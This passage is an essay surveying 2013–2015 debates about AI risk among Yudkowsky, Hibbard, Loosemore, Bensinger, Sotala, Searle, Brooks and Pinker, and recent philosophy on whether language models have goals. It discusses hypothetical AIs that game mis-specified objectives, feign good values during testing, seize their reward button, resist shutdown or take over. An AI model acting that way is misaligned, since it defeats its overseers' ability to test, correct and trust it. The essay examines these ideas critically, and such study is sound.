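Yudkowsky gave his clearest answer six days later. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile. Any computer can, since the two pictures have different pixels. But deciding whether they belong in the same class takes information that the pictures don't contain. He imagined a machine that learns from three human smiles, labelled positive, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. Years later it sees its first smiley faces. The rules "human smiles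 only" and "human smiles and smiley faces" both fit all fifteen training examples. However closely the machine studies the new pictures, it can't find out from them which rule its makers wanted it to learn.

Hibbard accepted "classify" as a better word than "recognise", but he still thought the scenario inconsistent. He argued that people agree widely about how to classify things, and that everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human being. A sufficiently intelligent mind would therefore learn to classify things as people do, he thought, if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. That condition assumes the machine would already have the right idea of what counts as agreement, which is the hard part. Yudkowsky had already suggested that such a machine might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

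An invented example shows how an intelligent machine could still favour smiley faces over smiling people. Suppose engineers freeze the recogniser, as in Hibbard's 2001 design, and it gives a smiling person 0.99 and a smiley face 0.60. The rest of the machine knows for certain that smiley faces aren't people. If the machine's objective is the sum of the scores, seventy kilograms of matter adds 0.99 as one smiling person, but 42 trillion as 70 trillion smiley faces weighing a nanogram each. The machine's knowledge that smiley faces aren't people doesn't affect the sum.

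The calculation works only because the recogniser is frozen and the objective adds up its scores. But Hibbard had warned in 2001 against expressing values as a single number, and by 2004 he had given up the frozen recogniser. So Yudkowsky showed that a brilliant machine could consistently make smiley faces, but not that every version of Hibbard's design would. In a later blog post, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's "indignant reply" and used the exchange as a lesson for other AI researchers. Loosemore took up the same exchange but argued the opposing side.

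### Loosemore's maverick nanny

Loosemore (2014) collected several of these scenarios in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The title comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written in *The New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip. Muehlhauser had described a superintelligence that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars, because it finds this easier than building them a utopia. Loosemore added Yudkowsky's smiley faces and Omohundro's resource-hungry robot, which he called the "Gobbling Psychopath". He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed the jars, yet Muehlhauser called a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

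Loosemore thought the advocates wrongly assumed one kind of design, which he named "Canonical Logical AI". Its basic elements are symbols that stand fairly transparently for things in the world. The machine combines these symbols into statements, attaches a degree of truth to each, and derives new statements by rule. Its goals are also statements, which it breaks into smaller goals, and it picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

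Loosemore contrasted logical designs with "swarm relaxation", a design closer to neural networks. Its basic elements need not stand for anything in particular, and each does some processing of its own. They keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, with no single constraint being decisive. In such a system, the idea of making people happy might be spread over thousands of small associations with consent, friendship, laughter and the absence of screaming. A plan to strap people to a drip would clash with many of these associations, whereas in a logical design one bad definition of happiness could let the plan through.

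Loosemore wrote that nobody had built a logical system with general intelligence, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, human beings, already existed. This is a reason to doubt that the first powerful AI would be a logical system, but it does little to show that a swarm relaxation system would be safe. One reader of the paper remarked that some humans will kill people who inconvenience them.

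Loosemore's central argument concerned what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that follows this doctrine may reach uncertain conclusions, but once it has reached one, it will not consider that its own reasoning may have misled it. Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would know it was fallible, because its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short. Yet the doctrine would require it to act as though it were infallible. He thought that no coherent system could tolerate this contradiction, and predicted that a logical AI would notice it and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system before it hurt anybody.

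To show that advocates assumed the doctrine, Loosemore imagined the programmers telling the nanny that its drip plan resulted from a design error. He said the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies "I don't care." He also cited a paper by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm about a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. He took this literalness to be the same doctrine.

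However, "I don't care" can mean two things. The machine might be certain that its plan is what the programmers wanted, in which case it is ignoring evidence. Or it might accept that they wanted something else but have no goal of giving them what they wanted. Only the first meaning conflicts with the machine knowing that it can make mistakes. Loosemore posted a longer version of the paper on LessWrong in 2015, in which the machine says it doesn't care because its conclusions are correct. That is the first meaning, but the advocates had meant the second.

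Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would happen if programmers added code to check a plan against their intentions. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea in 2011, but pointed out that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that had to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone.

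Yudkowsky pictured the check as a quantity for the machine to maximise, while Loosemore pictured a rule that stops it from acting until it has permission. Loosemore's objection is right about his version, but that version only works if the machine describes its plans honestly, in terms the programmers can follow, and recognises everything that counts as interfering with them. In the 2015 thread, a reader worried that the machine might have a concept that matched "forcing people" in most cases but differed in important ones. Loosemore answered that in a system of weak constraints, ideas such as manipulation, deception and harm would be connected, so nobody would need to list the hard cases in advance. He said he had held back many details of how such a system would work, partly because they would also help people build a powerful AI, so readers had little way to test this claim.

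### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer who later worked for MIRI, had replied in September 2013 to an earlier form of the argument. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Loosemore had written that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be unable to work out which end of a weapon to point at its enemy, and so would never become powerful.

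Bensinger replied that a superintelligence could understand a wish and still not try to grant it, or in his phrase, that the genie knows but doesn't care. He began with a mock proof that AI safety is easy, which leaves out this possibility. In the proof, someone wishes for a superintelligence to fulfil their values, and the result is a disaster. The machine can't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, because then it would not be a superintelligence. Nobody built it to hate people either so, according to the proof, the disaster can't have happened.

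He meant that a machine's model of the world is separate from its objective. A chess program can predict its opponent's moves by assuming that the opponent wants to win, without trying to help the opponent win. A superintelligence could likewise predict exactly what would please or horrify us and use the prediction for some other purpose. Hibbard's frozen recogniser has the same separation.

Bensinger argued that programmers can't simply tell the machine to do what they mean, because people have to write the first version, which he called the seed, before any machine is wise enough to advise them. Suppose they instruct it to become friendly as soon as it is clever enough to know what friendliness is. The seed can't yet follow that instruction as they intend it, so they have to give it criteria for recognising friendliness, and those criteria may contain mistakes. As the machine improves itself,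 it will learn what the programmers should have written, but, like the sand-counting machine whose owners now prefer shells, it will have no reason to accept the correction. Bensinger wrote that if the programmers do find code that makes a machine reliably care about their real intentions, they have solved the problem of friendliness, not avoided it.

He also doubted that following instructions was an easier goal to give a machine than human values. He thought the meanings of ordinary sentences might be just as complicated as those values, and that a machine could understand an order but leave itself dangerous latitude in how to carry it out. One sympathetic reader thought Loosemore wanted people to tell an AI in English to make them happy, and defended that as the safer plan. Loosemore replied that he had not proposed this and had only been examining other people's claims.

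The discussion soon turned sour. Loosemore complained that Yudkowsky had insulted him and that readers were downvoting his comments until they were hidden. He broke off his conversation with Bensinger, which he called productive, before the two had worked out which questions they disagreed about.

### Understanding, caring and building

There were three:

1. Would a superintelligence understand what people meant by their instructions?
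2. Would understanding what they meant make it do what they meant?
3. Would competent engineers build a superintelligence that understood and did something else?

Loosemore and Bensinger both thought a superintelligence would understand its instructions. Neither emphasized this agreement, and a decade later people argued over whether GPT-4's grasp of instructions had refuted the advocates of AI risk. Bensinger also showed that understanding alone would not make the machine comply. Loosemore doesn't argue against this in his paper, because the contradiction he found is between two of the machine's beliefs, and a machine can know what its makers want without having any goal that depends on what they want.

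Loosemore's argument about what engineers would build was stronger. In practice a team would spend years giving the machine tasks and watching what it did, whereas the advocates' stories often read as though someone types a sentence into a finished superintelligence that nobody has tested. Loosemore argued that if the machine tended to carry out plans that clashed with everything it knew about a task's purpose, the engineers would notice long before it could threaten anyone, and would fix it or give up on the design.

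Bensinger gave three reasons to expect dangerous machines before friendly ones. Far more people were working on general AI than on making it friendly. Intelligence helps with nearly any goal, while friendliness helps with very few. And engineers can more easily reward a machine for being clever than for giving the right answers to ethical dilemmas. These are good reasons to think builders might neglect friendliness, but they don't explain how a machine with the wrong goal gets through development unnoticed.

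A commenter under Bensinger's post offered an explanation. Suppose trainers press a reward button whenever an AI behaves morally. While the AI is weak, it behaves well and gets its reward. As it approaches human ability, it has a motive to tell the trainers that their training has made it moral. Once it can outwit them, it takes over the button. This is Bostrom's point about good behaviour during testing. It uses Loosemore's own premise, since the better a machine understands what its testers want, the more easily it can pass their tests for its own reasons.

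### The LessWrong thread of 2015

The longer version of Loosemore's paper drew many comments. One reader called the doctrine of infallibility completely crazy and said that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not believe it "at all". In their scenarios, this reader explained, the machine listens to people's protests and accepts that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It continues because the programmers gave it the goal of making people happy, not the goal of doing what programmers want.

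Loosemore answered that he had invented the doctrine only as a label for behaviour that advocates predicted. He also recalled that Omohundro, in conversation at the symposium, had accepted "without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were all discussing. The significance of this recollection depends on how Loosemore described the doctrine to him. If he described a machine that pursues its objective over its makers' protests, Omohundro was agreeing with his own theory. Omohundro is unlikely to have meant that such a machine would consider its reasoning infallible, because in his theory self-improving systems search themselves for mistakes.

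Another reader suggested that Loosemore was really describing "value infallibility or goal infallibility". A machine can doubt all its beliefs, including those about how to reach its goal, and still have no further standard for judging the goal itself. The reader imagined an AI that has to do whatever its programmers say will make humans happy. Someone could change its behaviour by convincing it that it had misunderstood the programmers, but no argument would convince it to listen to the rest of humanity instead. This name describes what the advocates believed and removes the contradiction, because a machine can accept that it may be wrong about any fact and still want paperclips.

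A third commenter noticed that Loosemore was using the doctrine in two senses. In one, the machine did foolish things because it thought them correct. In the other, it saw that they were foolish and did them anyway. Loosemore said he had always meant something close to the second, and he agreed that MIRI did not expect the machines it imagined to believe themselves infallible. But his paper derives the contradiction from the machine's knowledge that its *reasoning* can fail, so the argument does not apply to a machine that reasons well about a goal its makers regret.

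Loosemore's own example in the thread shows how he came to confuse a machine failing at its own goal with a machine failing to do what its programmers intended. He imagined a gardening AI with the goal of picking strawberries. Its plan calls for a flamethrower, and it goes ahead even though it knows that the kitchen will receive smears of charcoal. This machine is incompetent because it knowingly defeats its own goal. The nanny with the dopamine drip is different. If its programmers defined happiness as a certain state of the brain, the drip achieves the goal they gave it, just not what they intended.

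Some readers accused Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which means protecting a generalisation by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples. They said he had simply decided that nothing capable of the drip plan would count as a superintelligence. Loosemore replied that if someone blamed a sea slug for biting off a swimmer's leg, it would be no fallacy to answer that a sea slug could not have done it, because there is good evidence about what their mouths can do. He said his claim about superintelligence likewise rested on a careful look at how the imagined machine would have to work.

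The reply answers the charge in principle, because the claim that a certain mechanism can't produce general intelligence is substantive and doesn't depend on redefining a word. But Loosemore needed evidence about AI designs as good as our evidence about sea slugs, and he had only the failure of logic-based AI so far and his own experience as a designer.

Later in the thread, Loosemore stated his position more plainly than in the paper. He said that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the bizarre behaviour the advocates described, but he wasn't worried because he thought such mechanisms too erratic to reach superintelligence. He was conceding that the scenarios are coherent, at least as accounts of what those mechanisms would do with enough power, so the remaining disagreement was about engineering.

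One reader who worked on numerical optimisation offered some evidence against Loosemore's view. The mathematician George Dantzig wrote a program to design the best diet for losing weight, and it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had solved the problem as Dantzig had written it down. He and his wife could laugh at the answer because they read it before anyone acted on it, but the reader pointed out that computers increasingly act before anyone can check. The story shows that software can optimise very well without grasping context. Loosemore could fairly answer that a diet program is far from general intelligence, and that general intelligence may require a grasp of context.

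### Sotala's change of mind

At least one advocate came to think that Loosemore was partly right. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) admitted that he had not understood Loosemore's paper at first, mainly because it said that people like him were assuming a particular architecture, and he knew they weren't. Long discussions in a Facebook group on AI safety changed his view.

A series of increasingly open-ended tests persuaded Sotala. Programmers ask an AI to put a red block on a green one, then to turn off the lights, then to write a sonnet and discuss its first line. To carry out each request, the AI must know a good deal about what the programmers have in mind. An AI that ignored this knowledge so badly that it took "make people happy" as an order to put people on dopamine drips would have gone wrong much earlier, and might have written a sonnet when told to move the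 block. Sotala concluded that many of the standard thought experiments are misleading, although he still found them useful for laypeople who think a short rule could capture human values.

He then separated two claims that he thought Muehlhauser and Helm had conflated. The first is that an AI can be dangerous through mere indifference, which Sotala expected most people to accept. The second is that getting an AI to care about human values is so hard that we may fail even if we are very careful. Stories about literal-minded genies don't support the second claim, he wrote, because the genie would have failed its tests and because nobody can hard-wire a sentence like "maximize human happiness" into an AI.

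Sotala now defended only a weaker claim, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. He had once thought that the complexity of our values made failure very likely. But learning algorithms were picking up complicated concepts as a side effect of quite simple language tasks, which suggested that complexity was less of an obstacle than he had assumed.

He recognized that an AI with different values might hide them during testing, but he thought that anyone relying on this possibility had to explain why the AI would acquire different values when its teachers were trying to give it theirs. He suggested that the same lessons might be compatible with several sets of values, which would lead to different behavior only when the AI gained more power. An acquaintance of his with strong psychopathic traits had been charming and socially successful for years while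 believing that other people cried deliberately to win sympathy. An AI might similarly learn to behave well in order to get along while others can hold it accountable, and stop when they no longer can.

The insecure-code experiments by Betley and colleagues show that storing concepts in a distributed, context-sensitive way doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They used GPT-4o, a neural network, which is much closer to the kind of system Loosemore recommended than to the kind he attacked. But the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose, so the result doesn't show that a careful team would produce a badly behaved system by accident, which Loosemore denied.

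Sotala's estimate of the danger fell. He wrote that he and others at MIRI had once implied that humanity would probably fail even if its brightest minds worked on the problem with the utmost care. By 2015 he thought that if such people took the problem seriously and were cautious, they would "probably be able to crack it".

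## John Searle's 2014 review: can a machine want anything?

Loosemore and Bensinger disagreed about what a superintelligence would do with its goals, but both assumed it would have some. Searle rejected that assumption in October 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The 4th Revolution*, by the Oxford philosopher of information Luciano Floridi, for *The New York Review of Books*. He argued in the review, titled "What Your Computer Can't Know", that computers have no desires and so cannot set out to harm anybody.

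Searle was already famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering Chinese messages. His answers convince the Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, although he doesn't understand what he is writing. Searle thought that a computer running a program likewise manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean.

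### From a pocket calculator to a harmless superintelligence

The 2014 argument starts from a distinction between things that exist whatever anybody thinks and things that exist only because people take a certain attitude to them. Ned O'Gorman, in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), illustrates it with mountains and molecules on one side and money and marriage on the other. Searle called the first kind observer-independent and the second observer-relative. He then applied the distinction to computers:

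1. When a person adds two and two, the adding really takes place, in that person's mind.
2. When a pocket calculator does the sum, its circuits pass through a series of electrical states, which people interpret as addition. The electrical changes are observer-independent, but the addition is observer-relative.
3. The same is true of any computer, however powerful. Its "intelligence" and "motivation" are only our descriptions of its circuits.
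4. A real motive requires consciousness, and computers have none.
5. A machine that set out by itself to destroy us would need a real motive, so we need not fear one.

Searle allowed that a person could program robots to kill everyone they recognised as human, and that engineers might one day build a conscious machine if they reproduced whatever in the brain causes consciousness. He contrasted an artificial heart, which pumps blood, with a computer model of a heart, which does not. O'Gorman answered that even an artificial heart copies only part of the original, since it can't skip a beat in terror, and that resemblance to a mind may likewise come in degrees.

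*Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), a blog post, quotes the calculator passage and dismisses it as "a semantic quibble". This dismissal is too quick, because it matters a great deal whether a machine has experiences. The problem with Searle's argument is its last step, since by his own account the electrical changes in a computer are observer-independent, and so is whatever they cause. Even if an autopilot "computes" a course only because we choose to describe it that way, our description doesn't affect whether the plane hits a mountain.

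The last step also assumes that Bostrom was warning about malice. Searle wrote of "a maliciously motivated superintelligence", but Bostrom's sand-counting machine is not malicious. *Superintelligence* explicitly takes no position on whether such a machine would be conscious. In a footnote, Bostrom says he thinks a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) and that Searle is wrong to deny this, but that the question seems irrelevant to the book. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) noted that Searle mentions neither passage. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked an online forum whether Bostrom had ever replied to Searle. The best answer was probably that footnote, although Bostrom had published it before the review.

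Searle also said Bostrom expected intelligent computers "soon". But MIRI pointed out that Bostrom thought the experts in a recent survey had put too little probability on late arrival dates.

The letters that followed did not discuss Bostrom's argument. Colin McGinn (2014), another philosopher, praised the review for clearing up confusions about information and computation. Floridi, in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know, but he thought the pressing problem was what they could achieve anyway, in surroundings that people keep adapting to suit them. He also rejected the distinction between relative and absolute. Whether something is food, he wrote, depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but sand is never food. In his reply, Searle repeated that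 all information depends on conscious minds and did not address the food example.

### What a chess program wants

In his review, Searle argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, hadn't literally played chess, since it was not conscious of its queen or of anything else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had mocked this kind of objection years earlier in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, asking what would count as "really playing chess".

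A program of this type looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores each position it reaches. It then plays the move with the best score, assuming that the opponent will reply as well as possible. Suppose its knight can take a pawn, worth 1 point, but it would then lose its queen, worth 9. That line scores −8, while an ordinary rook move scores +0.3, so the program moves the rook. When we say that its goal is to win, we mean that positions likely to lead to a win get higher scores and that the program chooses its moves by those scores. If someone reversed the sign of every score, the program would search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

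This description leaves out a person's feelings. The program doesn't enjoy winning or dread losing, and it never thinks about chess between games. MIRI answered that an opponent has no reason to care about this. It imagined someone trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue could crush them. That person would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about, and would hardly care whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

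Hibbard had made the same point within days of the review, in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), writing that the danger of AI "is in its behavior". He quoted Searle as calling external behaviour irrelevant, which was a little unfair. Searle was advising people trying to build a conscious artificial brain, and elsewhere in the review he said behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying aircraft. But Searle did make an exception for a malicious superintelligence, and Hibbard's reply to that is sound.

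The mathematician Olle Häggström worked out this reply most fully in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He granted for the sake of argument that machines have no real desires, put a "z", for zombie, in front of each mental word, and asked what changes. Chess programs tune how they score positions by playing many fast games against themselves. One of them might come to give a high score to having both rooks on the same file when the pawns stand in a certain pattern, although no programmer told it to. It then has a z-desire to put its rooks there as a means to winning, and its opponent is no better off because the desire isn't real. Häggström saw no reason why a superintelligence that z-desires paperclips could not similarly form a z-desire to wipe out humanity.

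The example of the rooks shows only that a program can acquire new aims within a game. Häggström's stronger argument against Searle starts from Searle's own admission that a computer program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Some people are capable of wanting to kill everyone and of working towards it, so a program could take the same actions even if it wanted nothing.

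### Rodney Brooks on malevolent machines

Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, gave a different reason not to worry in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay on the site Robohub. He thought it a mistake to fear malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". His essay runs three things together under phrases such as "sentient volitional intelligence":

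| | What it asks | The Roomba | What Bostrom's argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Do the machine's actions steer towards some outcome? | Yes, a clean floor | Almost any outcome will do; ill will is unnecessary |
| Volition | Does it choose its next step without a person directing it? | Yes, within its cleaning routine | Yes |
| Capability | What can it bring about if people try to stop it? | Almost nothing | Enough to overcome them |

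Brooks's own example shows that a machine can have some of the three without the others. He called the Roomba perhaps the robot with the most volition and intention in the world. It sets out on schedule, steers around furniture that has been moved, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensor no longer detects grit. But it can't tell a person from any other obstacle. A remote-controlled bomber, by contrast, has great destructive power and no volition.

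Searle's serious argument was about machines' capability, not malice, and on this he really disagreed with the advocates. He wrote that a dangerous machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outmanoeuvre people, and enough insight into human beings to outwit them. He expected building one to take thousands of scientists and engineers, and probably centuries.

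But Brooks had little support for "centuries". He cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions to show that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. In a comment that MIRI quotes, Sotala replied that the study was a reason to avoid confidence in either direction. Brooks also wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, did not help machines work out what follows from a fact or what would follow if the fact were false. That part of his forecast has since failed, because language models, which are built with deep learning, now routinely do both.

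MIRI misread Brooks in turn. It accused him of fitting Bostrom to the stereotype of a panic about evil robots, but his essay never mentions Bostrom. He was complaining about press articles and prominent technology figures from outside AI. He did write that MIRI had researchers "worrying about evil AI", which misstated their concern. Soon afterwards, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) warned that "think" and "intelligence" are suitcase words, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words that people pack with many meanings. The term also fits "volition", which Brooks didn't list.

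### The intentional stance

Both sides could have used the intentional stance, an account by Dennett, who had argued with Searle for decades. Someone who takes this stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. They could in principle predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its chips or by tracing its code, but during a game it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules.

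An observer has to adopt the stance, but whether it predicts well depends on the system. In this respect a machine's goals are more like Floridi's food than like money. Peter Levine, a civic studies scholar, took Searle's review to show that computers are no more likely to rise up than furniture. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, he wrote that a computer doesn't want anything, any more than his table knows it is holding his computer up. But even if neither a chess program nor a table feels anything, supposing that the program wants to win lets us predict its moves in positions nobody has seen, while supposing that the table wants to hold up the computer adds nothing to what we can predict from its shape and strength.

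If Searle had used this account, he could have denied that machines have felt desires while accepting that their behaviour can be directed at a goal. The advocates could have explained that they used "goal" to describe such behaviour, without implying an inner life. Neither side would have had to accept Dennett's whole philosophy, which goes further. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, quotes Dennett's view that a system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and draws on it to argue that some AI agents have beliefs and desires. Searle would have rejected that conclusion, and the case for AI risk doesn't depend on it.

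### When "goal" promises too much

Searle's objection can still be defended, in a form he did not give it. Words such as "goal" and "motivation" lead us to expect behaviour we have seen in people. Someone who badly wants to win a chess match will practise at night, study the opponent's old games, and object if an official tries to stop play. Deep Blue did none of this. It ranked chess positions by score, and keeping itself switched on was never among its options.

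Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off, therefore needs more than Deep Blue had. It needs a model of the world that includes itself and its off switch, the ability to act outside the game, and an objective that keeps guiding it in situations unlike any it has met before. None of these requires feelings, but calling a program's objective a "goal" does not guarantee them either. A reader who infers that a program will defend itself because it has a goal is also assuming that it was built with these capabilities.

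In its post, MIRI openly stated Bostrom's assumption that someone can build a generalised Deep Blue, which would arrange physical objects as the original arranged chess pieces. Bostrom was less careful with his vocabulary. He warned readers about the word "drive" but put "will" in the title of the same paper.

MIRI also conceded that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as we do. If so, an unconscious machine would be harmless because it would not be intelligent enough. This is a better argument than Searle's, but he could hardly have used it after admitting that a program might duplicate everything a brain outwardly does.

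### Do language models want anything?

Philosophers now ask these questions about language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask separately whether a model represents the world internally and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that it does represent the world. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program to identify from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The second program was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

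On the second question, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. Models sometimes behave in games as though they were following a plan, but a goal explains their behaviour well only if that behaviour is stable enough. The 2024 version of the paper raised the possibility that the behaviour is "too disorganized and happenstance" to count as showing beliefs and desires. This doubt is what remains of Searle's objection, and researchers can test it without settling anything about consciousness.

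Other recent work stays closer to Searle's original position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or kinds of agency that people attribute to them. Even if both are right, little follows about safety, because a command to delete a file deletes it whether or not the model that wrote the command meant anything by it.

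Several philosophers have looked for a way to talk about models without deciding whether they can want anything. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks it is natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper", because an accurate description of what its internal settings dispose it to print is so clumsy. He still urges caution, since these systems work very differently from us. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, finds that treating models as having beliefs and desires predicts their behavior well, but he finds it hard to believe that they want to communicate.

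Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that Chalmers borrows a definition of belief much like Dennett's but uses it to define only quasi-belief, leaving open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Congdon gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which seemed to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

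The prefix "quasi-" serves the same purpose as Häggström's "z". It deals with the objection about consciousness but not the one about stability, because a model whose behaviour changes whenever someone rewords a request may have no lasting quasi-desires either. However, designers can supply some of the stability from outside the model. *AI Wellbeing* discusses agents that combine a language model with a written memory. One agent started with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the software consulted the agent's goals when deciding which new observations to attend to. The goal could last as long as the text did, even if the language model's behaviour was unstable.

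## Steven Pinker on Edge, 2014–2015: a critic states the advocates' own thesis

Unlike Searle, who thought that computers could not want anything, Pinker held that thinking is a kind of computation and motivation "a kind of feedback and control", so a machine could in principle match the human mind and then surpass it. He dismissed the danger for a different reason, in words that Bostrom could have used. He made his case on Edge twice in about two months, first in a short comment and then in an essay. Advocates replied to the comment within days and were still answering it after the essay had appeared.

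### Lanier's talk and the replies

News reports that the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned about AI prompted Lanier's talk. He was visiting Brockman in San Francisco and talked about the subject for an hour without a break. Much of the talk concerned money. Lanier said that translation programs depend on fresh examples from millions of human translators, and that presenting the program as an intelligent being hides the fact that nobody pays the translators.

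In a thought experiment about an AI takeover, Lanier imagined that somebody invents a small killer drone that anyone with a 3-D printer can make, and that swarms of them start attacking people. He argued that it hardly matters whether teenagers or an AI sent them, because the drones do the damage, and society should work on controlling drones. Muehlhauser replied in a footnote that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their "actuators", the parts that act on the world, and not because of their intelligence. Lanier's point holds for weapons that already exist, but it does not help much against a machine that can invent new ones.

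Edge listed eighteen commenters. Brockman had asked for comments on, "but not limited to", the talk, so a contributor might be answering Lanier, the press reports about Musk and Hawking, or Bostrom's book, and some confusion was likely. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, for instance, counted Lanier among those who had "raised an alarm about AI", although Lanier had called the alarm a fantasy.

Edge then made the subject its annual question for 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?" Gizmodo's *Edge asks the intellects* reproduced the text of the question, which referred to the Lanier conversation. Nearly 200 people sent essays, and the book version ran to 541 pages.

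### One thesis, two authors

In his 2014 comment, Pinker complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why brilliant robots would want to depose their masters or take over the world. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. His view of intelligence and goals is very close to the one Bostrom had published two years earlier:

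| | Pinker | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | The ability to find new means to a goal | Skill at prediction, planning and choosing means |
| How goals relate to it | They are "extraneous" to it | More or less any final goal could go with more or less any level of it |
| Why people are a poor guide to machines | Natural selection gave one species of primate its taste for power | Human minds sit close together in a vast space of possible minds |

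Pinker's claim is logically slightly weaker than Bostrom's. Someone could agree with Pinker that intelligence does not supply goals and still think that some goals are impossible for a very intelligent machine. But Pinker gave no sign of thinking so in either text, and he used the idea as Bostrom did, to warn against inferring a machine's goals from its intelligence.

Pinker took the fear to be that a smart machine will crave power, so he thought he could dispel it by arguing that intelligence does not bring that craving. This works as a reply to the dominance argument. He conceded that despots and serial killers exist, but said evolution produced them by shaping "testosterone-sensitive circuits". He added that the prophets of disaster never seemed to imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate.

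People did make the argument Pinker was attacking. In an essay for the same 2015 question, the computer designer Daniel Hillis predicted that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power", like us. Hillis went on to specify physical and computational power, so he may have meant something closer to the resources Omohundro discussed than to a tyrant's ambition, but a reader could easily take his essay as an example of the argument.

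In *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), Bensinger, by then writing for MIRI, collected excerpts from the essays by computer professionals. Two of them start from Pinker's premise but reach different conclusions. The AI researcher Joscha Bach called intelligence a toolbox that does not "entail motives and goals by itself", and, like Pinker, traced the human desire for power to primate evolution. Bach concluded that artificial minds would begin with the motives of the companies and governments that used them, and that those organisations would have to build such minds or go under. Yudkowsky began with Hume's gap between statements about what is and what ought to be. He wrote that if you take any mind that prefers a happy civilisation to a universe of paperclips, and reverse the step where it compares the two, you get a mind that prefers the paperclips. He saw this as a reason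 to take great care over the first powerful AI's objective.

Pinker recognized that intelligence alone would not make a machine cruel, but he did not mention that, by the same reasoning, it would not make a machine kind either.

### MIRI's reply

Muehlhauser replied on 18 November 2014, four days after the talk appeared, in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. He guessed that the contributors had not had time to read *Superintelligence*, and said some might be responding to arguments they had heard from other people.

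Muehlhauser first addressed when human-level AI might arrive. The physicist Lee Smolin had written that the worriers seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. Muehlhauser said that neither MIRI nor Bostrom's institute argued this way. Like Bostrom, he expected human-level AI later than the surveyed experts did, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of it was 2050.

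He then wrote that he was glad Pinker agreed with the orthogonality thesis, and he agreed with Pinker that expecting machines to be megalomaniacs was anthropomorphism. He worried instead about how a machine would pursue its goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, he wrote, would do best to turn everything it can reach into computers and to get rid of people, who might interrupt it with nuclear bombs or rival AIs.

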